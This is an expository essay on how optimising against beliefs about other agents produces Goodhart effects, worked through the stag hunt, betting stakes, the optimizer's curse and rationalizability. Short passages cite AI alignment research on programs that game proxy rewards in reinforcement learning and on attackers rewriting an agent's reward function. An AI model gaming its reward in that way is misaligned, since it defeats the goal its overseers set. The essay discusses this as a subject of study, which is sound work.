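# When the best reply to a belief about other agents fails: Goodhart effects among agents who reason about each other

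## Games, beliefs and Goodhart's law

Game theory studies situations in which several agents each make a choice and each agent's result depends on what all of them choose. The agents may be people, firms, states, animals or computer programs. An agent can seldom see what the others will do before it has to act, so it forms a belief about them and picks the option that scores best under that belief. Goodhart's law, from monetary economics, is that when people base decisions on a measure that stands in for something they care about, the measure tends to stop tracking that thing. The law is relevant to games because a score calculated from a belief about other agents is also a stand-in, in this case for the agent's actual result. An agent that chooses by such a score can go wrong in much the same way as a central bank that sets policy by a monetary target.

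### The stag hunt

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the strategies each can choose, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The stag hunt is a small example that goes back to a story told by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters, Ann and Bob, each decide whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. If both choose Stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses Stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who chooses Hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Each cell of the table shows Ann's payoff first and Bob's second.

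| | Bob: Stag | Bob: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Ann: Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Payoffs measure how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. If Ann cares whether Bob goes hungry, her payoffs already include that. A strategy in this game is one of the two actions. In games with several moves, it is a plan that specifies an action for every point where the player might have to decide.

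The hunters choose "simultaneously". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that this assumption is about what the players know. If Ann leaves home an hour before Bob, the game is the same as long as he does not learn which way she went.

### Beliefs and best responses

Ann's belief about Bob is the set of probabilities she assigns to what he will do. Write *p* for her probability that he chooses Stag. Her expected payoff from an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability:

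- Stag: 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- Hare: 3 × *p* + 3 × (1 − *p*) = 3

Stag has the higher expected payoff when 4*p* is greater than 3, that is, when *p* is above 3/4. At exactly 3/4 the two actions tie. If Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to choose either action, Stag is worth 2 to her and Hare 3, so she chooses Hare. She still chooses Hare when *p* is 0.7, although both hunters would rather share a stag than eat a hare each.

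A best response to a belief is a strategy with the highest expected payoff under that belief. Stag is Ann's best response to any *p* above 3/4, and Hare to any *p* below it. Game theorists call a player rational, in a narrow sense, when she plays a best response to her belief. The definition puts no condition on the belief. If Ann is 95 per cent sure that Bob will hunt the stag, playing Stag is rational even if Bob plays Hare and she gets 0.

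This way of thinking treats other people's choices as one more thing to be uncertain about. In a 1996 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker treated the acts of other agents like chance events and natural disasters, as facts about an uncertain world that an agent has degrees of belief about. On his view, games need no special concept of rationality. Unlike the weather, though, Bob is trying to predict Ann.

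### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no player could do better by changing only her own. (Stag, Stag) is an equilibrium because each hunter gets 4 and would get only 3 by switching to Hare. (Hare, Hare) is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to Stag alone would drop from 3 to 0. If Ann chooses Stag and Bob chooses Hare, they are not in equilibrium, because Ann would gain 3 by switching to Hare and Bob would gain 1 by switching to Stag.

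Players can also use a mixed strategy, choosing each action with some probability. The stag hunt also has one mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses Stag with probability 3/4. Each is then indifferent between the two actions and expects a payoff of 3. This equilibrium is fragile, because if Bob becomes even slightly more likely to choose Stag, Ann's best response is to choose Stag with certainty.

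So the hunters have two equilibria, one better for both of them than the other, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one they reach. The problem of settling on one of several equilibria is called equilibrium selection.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Ann might base her value of *p* on Bob's habits or on what she thinks he expects of her. A belief about what another agent believes is a higher-order belief, and it can change what she does. Suppose she takes Bob to be rational, and gives probability 0.6 to his being nearly sure, at 0.9, that she will choose Stag and 0.4 to his thinking it a toss-up. If he is nearly sure, he will choose Stag. If he thinks it a toss-up, he will choose Hare, because 0.5 is less than 3/4. Ann's probability that Bob chooses Stag is therefore 0.6, which makes Stag worth 2.4 to her, so she chooses Hare even though she thinks it more likely than not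 that Bob is nearly sure she will choose Stag.

The calculation works only because Ann's belief pairs each of Bob's possible states of mind with a choice. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a second-order belief as a joint probability over what the other player will do and what he believes. Separate probabilities for Bob's choice and his state of mind would not show whether his choice fits his belief, and so whether he is rational. Bob also has beliefs about Ann's second-order beliefs, she has beliefs about those, and so on without end. In 1967–68 the economist John Harsanyi found a compact way to represent this endless series of beliefs. He assigned each player a "type", which fixes what that player believes about the other players' choices and types, and so generates the entire series.

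Two assumptions about these beliefs recur in the theory. One is common belief in rationality, which holds when every player is rational, every player believes that the others are, every player believes that the others believe this, and so on at every level. Here "believes" means assigning probability 1. Under this assumption, players can choose only rationalizable strategies, which are best responses to some belief consistent with the assumption. In the stag hunt, both Stag and Hare are rationalizable.

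The other assumption is that all the agents have the same prior, called a common prior. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it starts from, before it has observed anything about the others. With a common prior, any later difference in the agents' beliefs comes from a difference in what they have observed.

Suppose Ann and Bob live on opposite sides of a valley, and each expects the other to hunt stag after seeing a clear sky and hare after seeing cloud. Under their common prior, both see a clear sky with probability 0.5, both see cloud with probability 0.3, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. If Ann sees a clear sky, the probability that Bob does too is 0.5 divided by 0.6, or about 0.83, which is high enough for her to choose Stag. If she sees cloud, the probability that Bob sees a clear sky is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 0.25, so she chooses Hare. The same calculation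 applies to Bob, so each hunter's plan is a best response to the other's.

In a variant of this example, only Bob's prior is different. He still gives each side of the valley a 0.6 chance of a clear sky, but he treats the two skies as independent. When he sees a clear sky on his side, he still gives Ann's side a 0.6 chance of being clear, so he goes for a hare. Ann also sees a clear sky, so she sets out for the stag and gets nothing, even though neither of them has miscalculated.

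The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in a model with finitely many possible situations, one can always find a prior for each player that yields that player's beliefs. The substantial assumption is that the same prior yields every player's beliefs.

### Goodhart's law

In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing the money supply. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), which the economist Charles Goodhart first presented at a conference in Sydney in 1975, described the experience that followed as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in several countries had begun to set targets for monetary aggregates, which measure the amount of money in an economy, because these had moved in step with incomes and hence with inflation. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's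 own, each country tended to choose the aggregate with the steadiest record. By 1975 many of the relationships between aggregates and incomes had broken down, most severely for the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets.

Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The same account calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The version most people know is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is broader than Goodhart's and, taken literally, too strong. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi note in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that machine learning researchers have developed formal accounts that distinguish cases where optimising a proxy still serves the intended goal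 from cases where it does harm.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe a regulator who cares about a goal but cannot observe it, and so acts on a proxy, a measure that has so far correlated with the goal. The regulator optimises by selecting only those states of the world in which the proxy is high. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal to collapse. They distinguish four ways this can happen.

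*Regressional* Goodhart requires only an imperfect measure. Suppose ability among job applicants follows a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and an unbiased test adds random error with the same standard deviation. On average, half of a score's distance from the mean is then error, so an applicant who scores 130 has an expected ability of 115. The employer has still found a good applicant, but the higher the score, the more it overstates ability on average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure. It probably contributed to the monetary case too, because an aggregate chosen for having the steadiest record of several is likely to owe some of that steadiness to luck.

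In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes the proxy into a region where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. An engineer who has learned from ordinary storms how much damage goes with each reading will then underestimate the damage from those stronger winds. An oversimplified model can cause the same problem even when the instrument is perfect. For example, a straight line may fit a curved relationship well within the observed range but badly outside it.

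Both of these can arise when the regulator only selects and does not intervene. *Causal* Goodhart arises when the regulator intervenes and the intervention alters the relationship. For example, a planner uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many in one area that they slow the wind there, though the map may have been accurate when the planner consulted it. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this variant requires no uncertainty or mistake about the relationships, but they then attribute it to mistaken causal understanding or lack of foresight, which seems to describe the planner better.

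The *adversarial* variant involves other agents with their own goals. The standard illustration is a story from colonial India, which may not be true. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to kill for the reward, so the numbers of dead and live cobras both rose. The regulator's reward created the motive here, but Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases without any reward, in which an agent knows what measure the regulator will use and manipulates the situation so that the regulator's choice serves the agent's goals. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) works out a statistical version. A forecaster fits a prediction rule to unmanipulated data, but the people it is later applied to can alter their data at a known cost. Common fitting methods that deliberately shrink the rule's weights then give biased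 predictions, and Hennessy and Goodhart derive how the bias depends on that shrinkage and on the cost of manipulation.

The four often occur together. In each of these examples, the proxy is something a person could record, such as a test score, a gauge reading or a count of dead snakes. Ann has no such record. If she is 90 per cent sure that Bob will choose Stag, then Stag scores 3.6 for her and Hare scores 3. The 3.6 is a believed payoff, a proxy for what she will actually get, and she computes it from her belief about Bob, who is also forming a belief about her. What happens when an agent optimises a score against its own belief about other agents?

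## How optimising against a belief goes wrong

An agent that picks the strategy it believes has the highest payoff tends to pick one whose payoff it overestimates. Its belief about the other agents may be wrong in general, or right on average but wrong when the agent acts on it. In both cases, the loss depends on how heavily the chosen strategy relies on what the others do.

### Believed payoff and actual payoff

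Let *q* be Ann's belief about Bob, and let *p* now stand for the true probabilities of his actions. (In the stag hunt calculations above, *p* was Ann's own estimate.) If Bob is a random hunter from the valley, *p* is the share of hunters who choose each action. Write u(*s*, *a*) for Ann's payoff when she plays strategy *s* and Bob takes action *a*. Her believed payoff from *s* weights each of these payoffs by her belief:

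u(*s*, *q*) = the sum, over Bob's actions *a*, of *q*(*a*) × u(*s*, *a*)

Her actual payoff, u(*s*, *p*), is the same sum with the true probabilities as weights. Ann cares about this payoff, but she can calculate only the one based on her belief. *Distributed Fictitious Play for Optimal Behavior of Multi-Agent Systems with Incomplete Information* (2016) defines an agent's choice in the same way, but warns that a best response to a belief is not always the best the agent can do, because it might do better by working out that the others are also responding to beliefs.

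The total variation distance *d* between *p* and *q* measures how wrong the belief is. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that *p* and *q* give to any one event, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*). If Ann gives Stag a probability of 0.9 and the true probability is 0.5, *d* is 0.4.

Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Replacing *q* with *p* moves a total probability of *d* from some of Bob's actions to others, and this can change the expected payoff of a strategy by at most *d*. So no strategy's believed payoff is more than *d* away from its actual payoff. Now let *s* be a best response to *q*, and let *t* be a best response to *p*, which is what Ann would play if she knew the truth. Then:

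- u(*s*, *p*) ≥ u(*s*, *q*) − *d*, because the score of *s* is at most *d* too high
- u(*s*, *q*) ≥ u(*t*, *q*), because *s* is a best response to *q*
- u(*t*, *q*) ≥ u(*t*, *p*) − *d*, because the score of *t* is at most *d* too low

Together these give u(*s*, *p*) ≥ u(*t*, *p*) − 2*d*, so Ann loses at most twice the total variation distance by replying to her belief instead of the truth.

A loss can come very close to that limit. Suppose two friends each have to choose one of two cafés without talking, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. One friend believes the other will go to the first café with probability 0.51, so she goes there, but the other always goes to the second. The distance between her belief and the other's behaviour is 0.51, and she loses the 1 she would have got by going to the second café.

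In the stag hunt, payoffs run from 0 to 4, so the bound is four times as large. When the believed probability is 0.9 and the true one is 0.5, the bound allows a loss of 3.2. Ann loses only 1, because Stag gives her 2 on average and Hare would have given her 3. She expected 3.6 from Stag, so its score was 1.6 too high, while Hare's score was correct. Of that 1.6, 0.6 is Stag's apparent lead over Hare, and the remaining 1 is Ann's loss.

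The bound is reassuring for an agent whose belief is nearly right or that can learn. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, uses this kind of learning to prove that certain AI agents in infinitely repeated games end up close to a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that the agents' priors don't rule out what the others actually do. If they do rule it out, a wrong belief can persist.

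### Why more choice can do more harm

The bound is proportional to the range of payoffs, which may be wider for an agent with more strategies. Suppose Ann makes a deal and can choose her stake, *x*. She gains *x* if her partner keeps the deal and loses 2*x* if he breaks it. She believes he will keep it with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.5.

- Believed payoff: 0.9 × *x* − 0.1 × 2*x* = 0.7*x*
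- Actual payoff: 0.5 × *x* − 0.5 × 2*x* = −0.5*x*

Each extra unit of stake raises the payoff Ann expects by 0.7 but lowers her actual average payoff by 0.5, so she always chooses the largest stake available. With a maximum stake of 1, she expects to gain 0.7 but loses 0.5 on average. Raising the maximum to 100 increases her expected gain to 70 and her average loss to 50, although her belief is no more wrong. Someone who picked a stake between 0 and 100 at random would lose 25 on average, half of what Ann loses by choosing the stake she believes is best.

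Overconfidence causes this harm only when the truth and Ann's belief lie on opposite sides of the break-even point, which is a probability of 2/3 that her partner keeps the deal. The strategies that score best then lose the most. If the true probability were 0.7, Ann's score would still be far too high, but each unit of stake would earn her 0.1 on average, and the largest stake would be the right choice.

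Admitting that she is unsure does not necessarily help Ann either. She might think it equally likely that her partner keeps every deal and that he keeps 80 per cent of them. Her probability that he will keep this one is then 0.9 again, and each unit of stake still has an expected payoff of 0.7. Expected payoff depends only on that average, so an agent that maximises it makes the same choice whether its 0.9 comes from long acquaintance or a guess.

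### The optimizer's curse

Ann's belief in these examples is wrong from the start. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing by a score also misleads an agent whose estimates are right on average. In their simplest illustration, three options are all truly worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each contains independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The overestimate grows with the number of options. For thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

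Smith and Winkler also varied how much the options' true values differ. They measured the resulting disappointment, which is the average amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate. An error in their simulation made their original figures too low, and their correction (2007) gives new ones.

| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option |
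|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The disappointment is greatest in the first row, where all the options are equally good and so the agent cannot choose badly. This supports a common reply to the optimizer's curse, that a biased score need not mean a bad choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the agent had no earlier reason to favour any option, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice on the evidence, though the agent should expect it to be worse than estimated. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an encyclopedia entry about AI alignment, credits a related point to Scott Garrabrant: when a proxy and a goal are positively correlated and jointly follow a bell curve, picking the highest proxy is the best way to get a high value of the goal.

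The reply fails when some estimates are noisier than others. Arbital gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and the noise in their estimates has a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the noise in their estimates has a standard deviation of $100. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten, because only the noisier estimates are likely to be very high.

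Noise in games is often unequal in this way, because an error in Ann's belief about Bob affects a strategy's score only to the extent that the strategy's payoff depends on Bob. If her probability that Bob plays Stag is too high by 0.1, the score of Stag is too high by 0.4 and the score of Hare doesn't change. For a stake of *x*, the same error adds 0.3*x* to the score.

Suppose 70 per cent of the hunters in the valley choose Stag. Stag is then worth 2.8 and Hare 3, so Ann should choose Hare. She estimates the share of stag hunters from the few hunters she has watched lately. Her estimate is 0.5 on half of her days and 0.9 on the other half, so it is right on average. When it is 0.5, she chooses Hare, expects 3 and gets 3. When it is 0.9, she chooses Stag, expects 3.6 and gets 2.8. Her average payoff is 2.9, slightly worse than if she had ignored her estimates and always chosen Hare. She never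 finds that Stag was better than she expected, because she doesn't hunt stag on days when her estimate is too low.

In Smith and Winkler's illustration, the estimates have independent errors, so a longer list of options gives more chances for an estimate to be too high by chance. Ann, however, calculates all her scores from one belief, so they share the same error. A longer list makes her more likely to find a strategy that is highly exposed to that error, such as a very large stake.

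A similar bias affects an agent that fits its strategy to a record of past play. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) connects the optimizer's curse to overfitting, in which a machine learning model fits chance patterns in its data. A poker player who tunes her play to twenty hands against an opponent will do better on those hands than on the next twenty.

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior before choosing. The noisier the estimate, the further the agent should move it towards what is typical. If Ann knew how much her estimates varied and what hunters usually do, she would lower her estimate from 0.9 to below 3/4 and stay with Hare. An agent that suspects its estimates err in a particular direction can also correct for that. *All I know is Goodhart* shows that an agent that expects a particular kind of gap between its proxy and its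 goal will no longer simply maximise the proxy.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that trusting the corrected estimate makes sense only if the prior allows for how the world really is. They doubt that any prior can account for the problems with a proposal when an optimiser has searched for proposals that score well under that same prior. Arbital makes the same objection, and adds that a wide search will also find any errors in how noisy the agent thinks its estimates are. In a game, a player's prior has to cover how other people reason, including how they reason about her.

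The damage selection can do depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure equal to the goal plus an error that is independent of the goal. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options fades extremely slowly as selection narrows. If very large errors are common enough relative to very large values of the goal, that correlation becomes negative, and selecting harder lowers the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. They suggest that in the harmful cases, selecting more narrowly than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive even when the overall correlation is 0.99.

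Ann's stakes don't fit El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main model, which assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Her discrepancy is 1.2*x* and her goal is −0.5*x*, so the options with the largest errors are also the worst ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat this kind of dependence as a separate worst case, in which the expected loss can grow without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account that drops the independence assumption.

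### The four variants with beliefs about agents

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four variants of Goodhart's law in terms of a regulator using a measure. Demski and Garrabrant identify the regressional variant with the optimizer's curse, but neither pair applies all four variants to beliefs about other players. The application below is an interpretation, not a published result.

The *regressional* variant occurs when an agent forms a belief from limited evidence and then uses it to choose among options. Ann might hunt with whichever of ten neighbours has turned up most reliably this year, but his record, like the top applicant's test score, is probably partly due to luck.

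In the *extremal* variant, an agent forms a belief in ordinary situations, and acting on it leads her into an unusual one. Suppose Ann correctly believes that her partner keeps small deals about 90 per cent of the time. A larger stake gives him more reason to cheat, so his probability of keeping a deal falls by 0.01 for each unit of stake. Ann has only made small deals with him, but she assumes 0.9 for deals of any size.

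| Stake | True probability that he keeps the deal | Ann's believed payoff | Her actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 7 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 14 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 21 | −6 |

Her actual payoff peaks at a stake of about 12 and then falls, but the payoff she expects keeps rising. She could not tell from her experience of small deals where the peak is.

*Causal* Goodhart requires that others can respond to what the agent does. For example, two shops both sell a lamp for 10. One owner has watched her rival charge 10 every week for a year, so she is almost certain that he will charge 10 next week. She cuts her price to 9 and expects to win most of his customers, but he sees the cut and matches it. Her belief was accurate for weeks when she also charged 10, but she had no evidence about what he would do if she charged 9. In the stag hunt, where the hunters choose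 simultaneously, this can happen only over several rounds.

In the *adversarial* variant, the other agent deliberately exploits the belief. A swindler might honour a dozen small deals so that Ann will trust him with a large one. Unlike the price-matching rival, who only defends his sales, the swindler manipulates Ann's evidence in advance. The risk that opponents will exploit a known belief is one of the main arguments for cautious play.

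Demski and Garrabrant think the variants tend to appear in a certain order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. That order seems less likely to hold in games. They put the adversarial variant last partly because a search has to be powerful before it produces strategies that work against the searcher. In a game, the opponent is there from the start and may need only a simple trick. Their other reason, that adversaries prefer to wait until testing is over before they manipulate anything, still applies to the swindler.

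### Manheim's multi-agent failures

The closest published account is in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018). Manheim defines a multi-agent optimisation failure as a case where an agent that could do well in some scenarios harms its own outcome because of what one or more other agents do. This happens because the agent's objective no longer matches its goal, or because the relationship it had learned between actions, measure and goal has changed. The definition applies to any kind of agent and doesn't require anyone to intend the harm, so it covers a hunter who goes after a stag alone.

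Manheim lists five ways this can happen. He traces all of them to "models that do not fully account for other agent behavior", an explanation that is convincing for three of the five.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example | Does it turn on a wrong model of others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate | Fishing fleets in different regions wipe out a shared stock | Yes |
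| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Scientists spend their effort competing for grants | Sometimes |
| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent seeks out cases that the victim's model handles badly | A chess program picks the openings in which its opponent is weakest | Yes |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent plants false evidence or hides true evidence | Traders post orders that they intend to cancel | Yes, about who produced the evidence and why |
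| Goal co-option | An opponent takes control of a system that the victim relies on | An attacker rewrites a program's reward function | Not mainly |

In Manheim's model of accidental steering, everyone gains from a larger total up to a threshold, and beyond it everyone loses. To bring beliefs into the model, suppose there are two fishing fleets. Each gets 10 plus the total catch if the total is at most 10, and 10 minus the total catch if it is more. Each fleet expects the other to catch 3, so each catches 7 and expects a payoff of 20. The total is 14, and both get −4. Their only mistake was about each other's catch. If each had expected the other to catch 5, each would have caught 5 and got 20. Manheim also cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

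Coordination failures are different because they can happen even when everyone's beliefs are correct, as in the equilibrium where Ann and Bob both hunt hares. Manheim notes that agents can find it hard to escape a bad equilibrium even when they share the same goals. In his model, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource and then have less money left to use what they win. They might waste money because they failed to foresee the other bids, or they might foresee them perfectly and bid anyway because whoever bids less gets a smaller share.

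Goal co-option doesn't depend much on beliefs about other agents' strategies either. If an attacker rewrites an agent's reward function, the agent may pursue the wrong thing even with an excellent model of the other agents. It could have guarded against the attack if it had foreseen it, but the failure doesn't come from how it chose among its strategies.

Manheim argues that failures of this general kind are unavoidable in complex systems. Every model has to simplify, and a player who models other players also has to model how they interpret her. In poker, a player's bet depends on her cards and on what she thinks the others will infer from the bet, and they may be betting to mislead her. In an earlier post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim said he was unsure whether his list was complete. In the paper, he calls it conceptually complete, but he mostly limits his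 examples to two parties and allows that larger groups might produce other kinds of failure.

### Ordinary error or Goodhart's law?

One could object that much of this has little to do with Goodhart's law. Ann thought Bob would probably hunt the stag, and she was wrong. She would have been just as wrong if she had made no choice. The monetary relationships Goodhart described held until governments relied on them, but Ann's belief was never accurate, so her decision cannot have made it inaccurate.

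Writers on Goodhart's law disagree about what it covers. Demski and Garrabrant use the name for how optimisation amplifies small differences between a stated target and what someone wants. The first stake example clearly counts under that definition, because the same error causes a larger loss as the choice of stakes widens. It doesn't count under Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter definition, because there was no useful relationship between proxy and goal for optimisation to break.

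*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a measurable test for Goodhart effects. Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it rewards. The researchers created simulated environments, such as small grids for a program to move around, and paired a true reward with proxies at various distances from it. They then made the program optimise each proxy harder and harder, and counted a case as "Goodharting" if the true reward first rose and then fell. This happened in 19.3 per cent of their experiments, so a wrong proxy does not always produce the effect.

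Ann's first set of stakes fails this test, since she loses from the first unit onwards. The partner who is less reliable with larger deals passes it. But the result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose Ann can also stay at home and get 0, while her belief is still 0.9 and the truth is still 0.5. If she picks at random from all three options, her actual payoff averages 1.67. If she uses her belief only to rule out staying at home, the lowest-scoring option, and then picks at random from the other two, she averages 2.5. If she takes Stag, the top-scoring option, she averages 2. Her payoff rises and then falls, but only because the list now includes an option that nobody would choose.

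A better criterion is how well the belief worked before the agent optimised against it. A loss is a Goodhart effect if the belief served the agent well until the agent used it to select strategies, or until others reacted to that selection. If the belief was a poor guide all along, the loss is an ordinary error, however much optimisation magnified it.

The first half of the criterion covers the partner who keeps small deals but not large ones, and the hunter whose estimates are right on average but too high on the days she acts on them by hunting stag. The second half covers the price-matching rival and the swindler, and other work supports it. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) treats Goodhart's law as a close relative of the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. Both warn that people change their behaviour once they know the measure or policy. *Choices, Risks,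 and Reward Reports* (2022) describes the law entirely in terms of other agents who learn to respond strategically. It warns that programs trained alongside each other could make the problem worse, because they may react to one another before human regulators can step in.

By this criterion, the original stag hunt with a belief of 0.9 and a truth of 0.5 is an ordinary error. So is the first stake example, though Demski and Garrabrant would probably disagree. How the fishing fleets should be classified depends on where their beliefs came from. If each fleet had correctly observed a catch of 3 in earlier years, and both expanded because of that observation, then both halves of the criterion apply. Neither half applies if each fleet guessed.

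The criterion is hard to apply to a single meeting between strangers, because the belief has no track record with the other person. One can ask how well it has worked with similar people, but the answer depends on who counts as similar.

The distinction matters mainly because it affects what an agent can do about the problem. If Ann's belief was always wrong, she could have found out by comparing it with how Bob and other hunters had behaved. A Goodhart effect is harder to catch this way. The shop owner could have checked a whole year of her rival's prices and found that she was right about every one.

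## Why rationality alone does not make beliefs correct

When Ann has no record of Bob's behaviour, she can still try to work out what he will do from his payoffs, her belief that he is rational, and her belief that he thinks the same of her. This is not always enough to determine his choice, so two rational hunters can be wrong about each other. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, argued that a player may have many reasons to play her part in a Nash equilibrium, but that rationality alone does not require it. Pearce (1984), working independently in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, asked what one can infer about a game's outcome from the players' rationality and information, and arrived at the same concept, rationalizability.

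### Which choices a rational player can defend

Bernheim assumes that players treat one another's choices as uncertain events, and that it is common knowledge that every player chooses rationally given some set of probabilities. In a game between Ann and Bob, Ann's choice must then be a best response to some belief about Bob. Every action she thinks Bob might take must be a best response to some belief he might hold about her, and every action he might then expect of her must be justified in the same way. A strategy is rationalizable if this chain of justifications can continue forever.

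Often the chain can continue forever because it is circular. In one of Bernheim's examples, two players have four strategies each, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to play their second strategy, which gives each a payoff of 3. The players' first and third strategies are also rationalizable, because they justify one another in a circle. The fourth strategies are not rationalizable, because one player would choose his only if he thought the other might choose hers, and no belief about him makes hers a best response. Players who keep to their first and third strategies are in effect trying to outguess each other. If both are equally good at it, they average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they would get in equilibrium.

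Every strategy that belongs to a Nash equilibrium is rationalizable, but some rationalizable strategies don't belong to any Nash equilibrium. Equilibrium also requires each player's expectations to match what the others do, and Bernheim's two premises don't include that condition.

### Eliminating strategies step by step

Nobody has to write out endless chains to find the rationalizable strategies. In a finite game, this procedure finds them:

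1. For each player, delete every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the others.
2. In the smaller game that remains, delete every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the others' remaining strategies.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete.

One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. A mixed strategy can dominate an action even when no single action does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that a strategy is a best response to no belief exactly when some other strategy, possibly a mixed one, strictly dominates it, so each deletion can be tested by checking for dominance. Deletions are final, because a strategy that does worse against all of the others' options still does worse when they have fewer.

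The encyclopedia gives a game in which Ann chooses a row and Bob a column:

| | Bob: *l* | Bob: *c* | Bob: *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: *x* | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: *y* | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Ann: *z* | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Bob will not play *r*, because *l* pays him more against every row. Ann would play *z* only for the 4 she gets if Bob plays *r*, so she will not play it if she believes he is rational. The procedure eliminates nothing else, so Ann may play *x* or *y* and Bob may play *l* or *c*. Two of these four combinations are mismatches, which pay each player 1 instead of 3.

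When players are rational and have common belief in rationality, they choose only strategies that survive this procedure. According to the encyclopedia, game theorists have called this result the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory, which studies players' knowledge and beliefs. Conversely, for any game, one can describe players who satisfy the assumption and might play any of the surviving combinations, including the mismatches. Common belief in rationality therefore cannot rule out more than the procedure does.

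The surviving set can be very large. Bernheim applied the idea to firms that choose how much to produce before they know what their competitors will produce. Suppose each unit costs 10 to make and sells for 22 minus the total output. With two firms, the procedure leaves only an output of 4 for each firm, which is the Nash equilibrium. With three firms, it removes only outputs above 6, the amount a monopolist would choose, so any output from 0 to 6 is rationalizable. Each firm might produce 6 because it believes the other two will produce nothing, and it could defend that belief by supposing that they expect their competitors to produce too much for them to make a profit. Each firm then expects a price of 16 and a profit of 36. If all three produce 6, the total is 18, the price falls to 4, and each firm loses 36. In equilibrium, each would have produced 3 and earned 9.

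### Two endless chains in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, the procedure deletes nothing, so Ann and Bob can each have a flawless argument for a different choice.

- *Ann's chain.* Ann chooses Stag because she believes Bob will choose Stag. She believes he will because she thinks he expects Stag from her. She thinks he expects it because she thinks he believes that she expects Stag from him, and so on at every level.
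- *Bob's chain.* Bob chooses Hare because he believes Ann will choose Hare. He believes she will because he thinks she expects Hare from him. He thinks she expects it because he thinks she believes that he expects Hare from her, and so on at every level.

Ann expects 4 and gets 0, and Bob expects 3 and gets 3. Neither expects the other to act irrationally at any level. Ann correctly believes that Bob is rational, that he believes she is rational, and so on at every further level. But she is wrong about what he expects, and she could not work it out from his rationality, because he would be just as rational if he expected Stag. The example does not depend on certainty, because Ann's chain of beliefs still holds if every probability of 1 in it becomes 0.8, which is above the threshold of 3/4.

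The mismatch arises because each player can hold any belief that is consistent with the other being rational. Bernheim says that whether a player expects her opponent to follow the usual solution or to try to outsmart her is a question of psychology, not rationality.
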